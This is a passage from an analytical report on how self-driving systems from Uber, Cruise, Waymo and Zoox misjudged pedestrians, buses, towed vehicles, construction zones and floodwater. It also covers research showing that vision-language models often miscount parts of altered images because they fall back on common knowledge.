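Many press accounts attribute the crash to a simpler fault. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, for instance, states that the software could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk.

One passage of the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* supports this reading. It gives the missing crosswalk as the reason the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and adds that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But the same report's description of the rules places the crosswalk at a later step, where the software assigned goals. The software did not assign a goal of crossing to a person away from a crosswalk, but if it continually detected that person as a pedestrian, it could still predict a path from the observed speed and direction.

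The NTSB's final report is clearer and gives three reasons for the wrong prediction: the system never identified her as a pedestrian, it discarded her history when the label changed, and its rules never gave a pedestrian, even one it had recognised, "an inherent goal of jaywalking".

Under the rules as the NTSB described them, a steady pedestrian label might have prevented the crash, because the software could then have extended her observed movement into the car's lane. If the crosswalk rule had stopped the software from recognising pedestrians, only changing that rule would have helped. Because the software assigned her no goal, its prediction depended on a steady label, which the classifier never supplied. The NTSB does not explain the classifier's failure in detail, beyond the general difficulty of identifying objects.

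Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. However, the goals its software used to predict movement did not include jaywalking.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software recognised an emergency, it suppressed its planned braking for one second to guard against false alarms. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. IEEE Spectrum wrote that the software alerted the driver during this second, but the NTSB found that no alert sounded when the suppression began. The operator heard one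 only 0.2 seconds before impact.

After the delay, if braking within Uber's limits could still avoid the collision, the software braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little in Tempe. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was only about 75 feet away, roughly half the distance it needed to stop within its braking limits, so the ban on braking for an unavoidable crash would still have applied. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that lifting both rules would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph only to the low thirties, because the system limited how quickly braking could increase. Uber raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed after the crash. By the same calculation,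 lifting both rules and using the new limit would have reduced the impact speed to the low twenties.

The NTSB accepted that a short suppression could be reasonable in a system still under development, where engineers expect errors. It objected to combining this with the ban on braking to lessen an impact, which left the car with less protection than a standard Volvo. Volvo's own emergency braking could respond to pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off. The two companies said that the Volvo system's radar could interfere with Uber's and that the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands.

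The NTSB's final report cites two tests of what Volvo's system might have done. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

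The operator, Uber's last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and it rarely checked video from the cameras facing its operators.

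### Uber's changes and its test of them

When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions even when the label changed. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed the suppression and allowed hard braking to lessen an unavoidable crash, and Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms from these changes, but it was then testing its cars at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence about higher speeds.

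The NTSB asked how the changes would have affected the Tempe crash, and Uber simulated it with a September 2018 version of its software. According to Uber, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which prevented the crash in the simulation.

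This test comes closer than anything at Williston or in the BlueCruise crashes to changing the prior while holding the input fixed. It is still weak evidence that any particular rule caused the crash, both because Uber tested its own product and because the new software changed the rules for goals, history and braking together, along with other things that the NTSB does not list. The new software also produced a correct label within about a second of the first detection. Keeping history after a label change does not obviously explain that improvement, so Uber had probably changed how the software recognised objects too. If the label had stayed "pedestrian" from that point on, even the old rules could have predicted a crossing.

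The two NTSB reports also differ on what input Uber used for the simulation. The *Vehicle Automation Report* refers to the sensor data from the crash, whereas the final report refers to the road environment and the pedestrian's known positions. A correct label is stronger evidence if the software produced it from the original lidar points than from a reconstructed scene. A more informative test would keep the original sequence of wrong labels and change only the rule that discarded history, then repeat the run with only the goals changed. Neither report describes such a test.

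### Passing doubt on to the next module

Keeping an object's history does not solve the whole problem, because the software can still commit to a wrong label. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, pointed out that a classifier often gives a probability for every label, but that prediction methods typically use only the most likely one. An alternative is to weight the prediction for each label by the probability of that label:

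P(crossing) = sum over all labels of P(label) × P(crossing, given that label)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an object has a 50% chance of being a vehicle, 30% of being a bicycle and 20% of being a pedestrian. If the chances that each will cross are 1%, 5% and 50%, the overall chance of crossing is 0.5% + 1.5% + 10%, or 12%. A predictor that treats the "vehicle" label as certain would give 1%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the braking threshold is about 9%, so the car would brake at the 12% estimate but not at the 1% estimate.

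Ivanovic and colleagues built a predictor that learns from examples how to use the whole list of probabilities, instead of applying this sum directly. On two driving datasets, it predicted movement better than existing methods when the labels were uncertain. Their evidence also shows that other software shared the weakness in Uber's. In a dataset from Lyft's self-driving unit, the most likely label changed during observation for 2.1% of all road users and objects. One was a pedestrian standing beside the car and waiting to cross, whom the software labeled as a car.

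The researchers smoothed the labels over time by taking a majority vote over each half-second, but this corrected only 1% to 3% of the switches because the wrong labels usually lasted longer. The "bicycle" label in Tempe lasted a full second, so a similar vote would probably have kept it.

Passing label probabilities to the predictor helps only if they reflect the classifier's uncertainty. In the Lyft data, the most likely label had an average probability above 90%, even though labels were switching. The team therefore collected a second dataset in Tokyo with less confident classifications. In that dataset, the top label was correct 96.8% of the time, and the correct label was among the top three 99.2% of the time. When the top label was wrong, the correct one was therefore usually second or third, and a predictor that uses only the top label loses that information. In Tempe, however, even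 a well-calibrated probability of "pedestrian" might have made little difference as long as the system did not associate that label with crossing.

Research on prediction still relies on these assumptions. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of the field, found that predictors still typically take the most likely label, and that tracking errors can significantly degrade their results. *HiMAP* (2026) adds that nearly all prediction methods assume reliable tracking, although trackers lose objects or swap their identities in crowded scenes. It proposes rebuilding each object's past path from separate detections, so that the prediction does not depend on a stable identity. These findings concern published methods, and companies' own software may differ.

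### Vehicles made of linked parts

In two later cases the label was probably adequate, and the error was an assumption about how joined parts move together. On 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. The car was traveling at about 10 mph, and no one was injured.

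According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with NHTSA, the car initially detected both sections of the bus pulling out of a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section completely hid the front section, and within a few seconds the bus slowed. Cruise's software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car began braking too late.

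The software correctly assumed that the two joined sections move together, so it should have inferred from the visible slowing of the rear that the front had slowed too. Instead, as Cruise explained in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front rather than the actual movement of the rear.

Uber's software in Tempe discarded an object's history when it should have kept it, but this case shows that a system can also rely too much on history. Cruise's software gave an earlier view too much weight against a current one. Remembering hidden objects is often useful, for example when a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, but a system that does so must still revise its prediction for an object's hidden part when a visible part contradicts it.

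The bus case is in one respect a stronger example than Tempe of expectation overriding evidence, because Cruise itself identified both the expectation and the evidence against it. The rear section of the bus was in view directly ahead, but the error followed the path predicted for the front section. This interpretation relies entirely on Cruise's account, which includes no log of speeds or detections.

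Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and updated all 300 affected systems on 25 March, two days after the crash. It said its tests showed that the same error would not recur, but it did not describe the new rule. The company also said it had found no other such collision in more than a million driverless miles, and that simulations rarely produced one even in very similar conditions. For the collision to happen, the bus had to block the car's view of its own front section and then slow down shortly afterwards, close to the car. An ordinary test with a slowing bus could easily have missed that sequence.

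### A pickup that did not follow its tow truck

The Phoenix collisions happened on 11 December 2023, when a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The tow truck was driving straight, but the pickup hung out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car was carrying a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

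A towed vehicle normally settles into line behind the vehicle pulling it, but this pickup's turned wheels held it at a constant angle and off to one side of the tow truck's path. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup's rearmost axle was at a significant steering angle. This was its front axle, which steers, because the pickup was facing backwards.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, which led the software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. The company does not say what the software predicted. The software may have expected the pickup to swing into line behind the tow truck and leave the travel lane. The filing's emphasis on the pickup "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle" fits this explanation. Or the software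 may have predicted the pickup's path from the direction it was pointing, which would be a poor guide for a vehicle travelling backwards at an angle.

Either expectation would work for most vehicles, and the pickup's steady position would have been evidence against it. But Waymo has not published how long each car observed the pickup, how accurately it measured the angle or which path it predicted. A random fault is less likely because two cars hit the same pickup. The second collision does not help to separate a strong expectation from a lack of skill, though, because both cars would have shared either one. The towed pickup is therefore a less certain example than the bus, where Cruise described the prediction that misled its car.

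Waymo began installing new software on 20 December 2023 and finished on 12 January 2024, and its filing covers 444 vehicles. The company described the configuration as exceptionally rare but did not explain in either of its accounts what the update changed, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the fix is. The new software might only handle pickups towed at an angle, or it might give more weight to the observed movement of any towed object, which would also help with a trailer that had come partly loose.

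### Too much confidence in another driver

A more recent collision involved an ordinary car and a common manoeuvre. On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, a car slowly approached the path of an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the other car would continue forward. The other driver stopped to give way, and the vehicles collided. Nobody was injured, and Zoox recalled 270 vehicles.

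Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributed the risk to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other vehicle's behaviour at speeds above 40 mph. Expecting the car to continue may have been reasonable, since drivers who edge forward often keep going. Excessive confidence is a separate error, because it can favour a manoeuvre that is safe only if the prediction is right. If the software had assigned a higher probability to a stop, it might have slowed earlier, even if that probability was still low. High speed leaves less room to correct the mistake. At 40 mph, a car travels about 30 feet in the half-second it might take to detect that the other driver has stopped.

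## Misjudging closed roads, floodwater and the aftermath of a collision

A car can detect every object around it and still misjudge the situation. For example, a car that steers between two traffic cones avoids both obstacles but may enter a closed lane. The cases below involve expectations about a whole scene, such as whether a road is open, whether water is shallow enough to drive through, and what to do after a collision.

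### Thirteen entries into closed freeways

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 automated driving systems because they could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. The recall covered its fifth-generation systems that could use freeways without a human driver. Waymo listed thirteen cases of its cars entering these zones in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction.

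Waymo wrote that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. It attributed the Bay Area entries to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to failing to recognise the construction zone, or to both. It did not say what the other hazards were.

Either fault can put a car in a closed lane. In an invented example, suppose a hazard ahead gives staying in the current lane an expected penalty of 5. The expected penalty for moving into the next lane is the probability that it is closed times the penalty the software assigns to entering a closed lane.

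| Situation | Probability that the next lane is closed | Cost assigned to entering a closed lane | Expected cost of moving over | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure recognised and ranked correctly | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | Stay |
| Closure not recognised | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | Move over |
| Closure recognised but ranked too low | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | Move over |

Waymo's explanation is consistent with two kinds of failure. The software may not recognise the closure, possibly because its prior is too strong. Or it may recognise the closure but rank it too low, which is an error in its decision rather than its estimate.

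The cars in both cities probably received usable evidence of the closures. Road crews put up closure signs and cones for drivers to see, and Waymo did not mention bad weather or a sensor fault. A car that passes between cones without touching them has probably detected them as obstacles. But in a 19 May post reproduced by Barmann (2026) in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, one passenger wrote that the car "blasted through cones", swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police.

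All thirteen errors matched the prior, because nearly every freeway lane a car encounters is open. But repeated errors by cars running the same software could result from either a strong prior or an inability to recognise the scene, as with the two collisions with the towed pickup. Waymo has not published a replay with only the prior or only the ranking changed, so there is not enough public evidence to determine whether these failures were prior-dominated.

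Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Because the update changed both recognition and ranking, no one could tell from its results which had been at fault.

The company also began identifying planned closures in advance and using remote assistance more often, in which a person elsewhere responds to a vehicle's queries or suggests a course. Advance notice raises the car's initial estimate of the probability that a ramp is closed, but it depends on accurate construction schedules and does not help when police close a lane after a crash.

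### New entries in November and California's freeway ban

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Barmann reported on 30 July that its cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on a freeway in San Francisco. According to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the officers were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back the traffic behind them.

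California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November. Its spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and said the ban would last until Waymo showed it had corrected the problems. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets, but its cars continued to use ordinary streets. The company said the recent construction-zone encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026.

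According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV also pointed out that the new entries followed Waymo's corrective actions after May. This is modest evidence that recognition was at least part of the problem, because the June update should have kept the cars out if they had recognised every closure and only ranked it too low. That inference fails if Waymo's new ranking was still too low, or if the November entries had a different cause.

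Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company attributed the freeway problem to unusual circumstances and was still developing a remedy. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported eleven entries into closed lanes, a count that other news reports do not confirm. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, also gave the total as 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record mentioned a report of 3,871, which may come from the June recall.

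In the traffic-direction recall, cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Cars in an earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), made a similar error when they stopped for school buses and then set off too soon. An expectation that traffic will soon start moving again could explain both errors, and an expectation that slow vehicles should be passed could explain what the car did at the traffic break. These explanations are guesses, because Waymo has not published what the software detected or predicted in either situation.

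### Slowing down for floodwater without stopping

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo completed, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 systems because they might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

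The software recognised that the water might be impassable, and the car slowed but did not stop. It may have had separate thresholds for slowing and stopping, and its estimate may have fallen between them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car slows when the probability of impassable water exceeds 0.1 and stops when it exceeds 0.6. At an estimate of 0.4, it would slow down but still drive into the water.

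A prior could have contributed by lowering the estimated probability that the water was impassable, since most water on roads is shallow. The stopping threshold could also have been too high. Under the cost rule for braking, a threshold of 0.6 makes sense only if a needless stop is 1.5 times as bad as driving into impassable water, which would be hard to defend for a car that has already slowed down. The software may also have had no rule for stopping here.

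The defect was limited to faster roads, which suggests that the problem lay in the decision rule. Stopping in a lane is more dangerous on these roads, so a designer might reasonably require more certainty before the vehicle stops. Higher speed also leaves less time to examine the water, which could affect the estimate, though slowing down should recover some of that time.

On this evidence, the flood case does not qualify as a prior-dominated failure. The car may have perceived the water correctly and responded wrongly, and Waymo has not published the car's estimate or a replay that would show otherwise. More accurate classification might not have helped much, because cameras and lidar can usually measure the surface of muddy water but not its depth. A car that cannot measure the depth has to base its decision on how much harm a mistake could cause.

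On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict driving when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This interim remedy did not change how the cars judged water. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

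### Moving again with a person under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis as an appendix to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on how the company had dealt with regulators after the crash.

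Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based on the estimated severity, which depended partly on which side of the car had made contact. The software inferred the side from the object's tracked position just before impact. But the pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software inferred a side impact.

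Because the software inferred a side impact rather than a frontal one, it triggered an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop. This manoeuvre takes the car to the edge of the road, away from moving traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its stored map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not register that the car had reached an acceptable place to stop, and the car drove on.

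The table combines Exponent's timeline with the evidence that something was wrong.

| Time from first contact | Evidence | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds before | Something occupied the space directly ahead | Began to steer and brake |
| 0 seconds | The front bumper hit the pedestrian | Detected a collision but placed it on the side |
| 0.23 seconds after | The left front wheel ran over her, triggering the anti-lock brakes | Kept braking |
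| 1.78 to 1.83 seconds after | Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera | Stopped briefly, then set off |
| 3.8 seconds after | Her body resisted the car's movement, triggering traction control | Kept moving |
| 5.8 seconds after | The left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others | Detected a degraded state and began its final stop |
| 8.8 seconds after | Her legs were still visible to the camera | Came to rest |

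Her legs were in that camera's view from the impact until the car's final stop. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Before it moved again, the car had also just braked for something directly in front of it, which was evidence against a side impact. Cruise redacted much of Exponent's description of the collision detection system, so outsiders cannot tell whether it could use the braking data or the camera images.

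Koopman (2024) wrote in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car acted as though it had forgotten the pedestrian. It had first tracked her 38 seconds before hitting her, and its camera had captured the Nissan hitting her. Koopman argued that this recent history should have kept the car stationary at least until a remote operator allowed it to move. The operators did not connect until it was already pulling over. The car stopped because its software detected a wheel problem, not because it recognised that someone was trapped. If it had not detected that problem, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

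An unstable label helped produce the wrong prediction in Tempe, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the Cruise car's second movement, because Cruise's collision software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects like a pedestrian. A steady "pedestrian" label in the wrong position would have led to the same manoeuvre.

The collision software had usable evidence against its side-impact inference, at least if it could have used the camera and braking data. But nothing in Exponent's analysis suggests that the software had a prior favoring side impacts. It placed the collision on the side because its tracking data were incomplete, so poor tracking explains the error better than an overweighted prior does.

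The map error is a better candidate for a prior-dominated failure. The map was a stored expectation about that street. The cameras showed the car between the Nissan on its left and a bike lane behind flexible posts on its right, but the software followed the map and looked for another place to stop. With a correct map and the same sensor data, the car would already have met the location requirement for the manoeuvre, so it would probably have stayed where it was. This comes close to changing the prior while holding the input fixed, but it is an inference from a documented rule, not the result of a rerun. The second movement therefore qualifies in part as a prior-dominated failure. Exponent treated the map error as a contributing factor and the side-impact inference as the root cause.

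Cruise's choice of manoeuvre also relied on the assumption that a car should clear the road after a less serious collision. This makes sense after a scrape with another vehicle, when stopping in traffic could cause a second crash, but it can be disastrous if someone is under the car. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

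The record is less clear about why the robotaxi failed to brake before it hit the pedestrian. Its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide or that one might then enter the robotaxi's lane. This could reflect an expectation that road users will continue on their own paths, or an inability to predict collisions between other road users. Neither Exponent nor Koopman reported a test that would distinguish these explanations.

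Exponent and Koopman also disagreed about whether the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Yet it calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough to avoid the collision, and Koopman used that figure to argue that the car could have stopped. Koopman's analysis is independent of Cruise but relies on the same two reports, so it adds no new measurements.

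Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It cited research in which drivers took about 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to expected hazards, but 2 to 3 seconds for unexpected ones at night. Human drivers are also slower to respond to what they don't expect, although that does not excuse the car's second movement.

### What Waymo's overall crash record can and cannot settle

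Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. If the comparison is sound, the failures described here occurred in a fleet that was much safer on average than human drivers.

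Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers and roads it treats as comparable. The analysis period ended before the November freeway events. A later cut-off would still have missed the November construction-zone entries, because driving past road workers without hitting anyone does not count as an injury crash. The overall rate also combines ordinary streets with freeways, so it could stay low even if a particular type of freeway error became more common.

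Mileage totals can reveal little about rare situations. Quinn Emanuel described the October 2023 crash in San Francisco as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving, so Cruise's earlier mileage could not have shown what the car would do with a person trapped underneath it.

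## Vision-language models that answer from knowledge instead of the image

None of the driving cases so far was rerun with only one expectation changed, so it was often unclear whether the software had a strong prior or lacked a skill. Vision-language models (VLMs) are easier to test, because researchers can change one detail of a picture, ask the same question about both versions and repeat this for hundreds of pictures. The results are also relevant to the vehicles and robots that rely on VLMs.

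### How a picture becomes an answer

A typical VLM joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder divides the image into a grid of patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. A projection layer then converts these lists into the form the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model processes the resulting image tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question.

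The language model combines the tokens through a calculation called attention, which gives each token a score, z, and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(z_j) / sum of exp(z_k) over all tokens k

Tokens with more weight contribute more to the next layer. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word and uses those probabilities to generate its answer.

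Nothing in this procedure makes the answer depend on the image tokens. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision Language Models are Biased* that language models learn visual facts from text alone, such as that chickens have two legs. Most photographs of chickens show two legs, so a model that recognises a chicken and answers "two" is nearly always right, and its training does little to make it count. Comparing the model's answers with and without the picture can expose this shortcut, and a runtime monitor could make the same comparison while a vehicle is driving.

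The odds form of Bayes' rule helps to separate two possible causes of a wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior from common knowledge favours four legs over five by 1,000 to 1, and that the model's reading of the picture favours five by 50 to 1. The combined odds still favour four legs by 20 to 1. The prior may be too strong for the situation, or the reading may be too weak, since five clearly separate legs should be much stronger evidence than 50 to 1. A VLM may not calculate anything like this internally, but experiments can try to change either the prior or the reading.

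### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

Alzahrani and colleagues built their CounterCount dataset from 554 pairs of images. For each pair, an image generator made an ordinary picture, such as a car with four wheels, and then changed the number of one part, such as giving the car six wheels, while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. The edited picture is a counterfactual image, meaning that one fact in it contradicts common knowledge. The researchers checked every pair by hand and regenerated the ones that failed. The dataset covers 379 subjects, from giraffes to currency symbols, and most of the counts are small.

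Each question had four numbers to choose from, including the correct count and the canonical answer, which is the one expected from common knowledge. People were right on 98.9% of the factual images and 97.5% of the counterfactual ones, while the 16 VLMs averaged 91.6% and 49.5%.

Fourteen of these models have downloadable weights. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on factual images, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on counterfactual ones. Gemma-4-31B did best on the counterfactual images, with 64.6%. The researchers ran these tests around September 2026 and switched reasoning off for the main runs, so the scores do not measure each model's best possible performance.

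The human scores slightly overstate how well a typical person does, because each is a majority vote of 25 people. These people had also passed a qualifying trial in which six of the ten pictures had unusual counts, so they knew to expect them. A smaller study by Vo and colleagues measured individuals. People who saw an animal with an extra leg for two seconds counted correctly 94% of the time. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second were right only half the time, and 34% of their answers were the normal number. People also fall back on what they expect when they have too little time to look, but the models had no such time limit.

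The canonical answer accounted for 77% of errors on counterfactual images, compared with the third expected if the models had picked at random among the four options. The effect did not depend on the multiple-choice format, since about 74% of errors were still canonical when the models had to supply the number themselves. In that format, they were right on 46.8% of counterfactual images.

The models were much more likely to wrongly give the canonical answer when the generator had removed parts from an image (64% to 67% of images) than when it had added them (22% to 36%). Filling in a missing part is often sensible, because a leg that doesn't appear in an ordinary photograph is usually hidden behind another, whereas an extra leg can't be explained that way. In CounterCount, though, the researchers had checked that the edited area was fully visible, and people had little trouble with the images.

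Vo and colleagues found an even larger drop with their dataset, VLMBias. It has 1,392 images, counting three sizes of each picture, and covers seven subjects, including animals, logos, flags and game boards. They tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but they averaged 17% on the altered pictures in the main test, where 76% of their answers fit the usual version instead. They were right 2% of the time about animals with one extra leg.

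One of the seven subjects doesn't involve common knowledge. The researchers drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, then broke the pattern in one cell. The models counted that cell correctly 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers were the number that fit the pattern. Nobody had published these grids before, so the expectation must have come from the rest of the picture. A model can therefore pick up a misleading expectation from the image itself as well as from its training.

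### What loosens the expected answer

Alzahrani and colleagues then changed the pictures, the instructions and the models' internal workings to find out what causes the canonical answers. The table gives the average effect on multiple-choice answers about counterfactual images, in percentage points.

| Change | Models tested | Correct answers | Canonical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject's name with a general word | 16 | Almost none | Almost none |
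| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that images may be altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthen attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Asking about "this animal" instead of "this parrot" made no difference, which suggests that recognising the parrot in the picture is enough to bring up its usual number of legs. When Vo and colleagues added names to neutral questions, however, the average accuracy of the two models they tested fell from 18.4% to 13.7%. Most of that drop came from chess pieces, where accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Accuracy on animals did not change, but it was already close to zero. A name may matter less when the subject is obvious than when the model would otherwise have had to examine the picture.

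Blurring removes information, so it should not have helped if the models had failed only because they could not see well enough. The improvement suggests that recognising the whole subject causes some of the errors. The effect may be larger than 4.3 points, since a model can still recognise a bird from a sharp leg or feather. When Vo and colleagues removed the background completely, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. But they redrew some of the flags and boards to look quite different, which may also have made the counting easier.

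The models received a warning that "counts may be unrealistic" and an instruction to count only what they saw. This is close to the most demanding test of a prior-dominated failure, because it should weaken the prior while the picture stays the same. Yet average accuracy rose only to 53.8%. Either the models barely adjusted their expectations, or they did adjust them but their reading of the picture was too imprecise to give the right number.

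Vo and colleagues found signs of both problems when they gave two models much stronger help with the altered animals. They showed each model a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, and told it that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. o4-mini then gave the animal's usual leg count in 13% of answers, down from 97%, but its correct answers rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Even when it stopped giving the expected answer, it usually still got the count wrong. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, though some of that gain may come from copying the five-legged example, since every altered mammal in the test also had five legs.

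Reasoning helped about as much as the warning did. Alzahrani and colleagues tested it on two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma-4 models, running each once with some randomness in the answers, so the result for any one model is uncertain. In the VLMBias tests, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. The models set their own reasoning length, which may have been longest on hard questions, so the decline doesn't prove that long reasoning reduces accuracy. On 36% of the questions, o3 did no reasoning.

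### Whether the right count is already inside the model

A model can answer wrongly even when it has encoded the information needed to answer correctly. Alzahrani and colleagues looked for signs of this in two models' attention. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the parts it was counting 35% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and Gemma-3-4B gave them 20% more. Clearer pictures could cause both the extra attention and the correct answers, so the researchers also changed the attention directly.

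The researchers did this by adding log(α) to the score z of each token that covered the counted parts, which multiplies exp(z) by α. If those tokens originally receive 5% of the weight, setting α to 3 raises their share to 15 / (15 + 95), or about 14%. In some runs, they also blocked the rest of the image. They applied the change only to the 5% to 10% of attention calculations that already focused most on the right area.

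All 14 models improved, by an average of 3.3 points. The intervention gave them no new view of the picture, so at least some of the evidence for the correct count must already have reached them but had too little influence on their answers. The average gain is an upper estimate for this method because the researchers reported the best of 12 settings for each model. They also gave the software the location of the relevant part of the image, which a vehicle facing an unfamiliar object would not have.

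Stronger attention to the relevant part of an image does not always produce a correct answer. Vo and colleagues describe an Audi logo altered to have five rings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five but answered that there were four.

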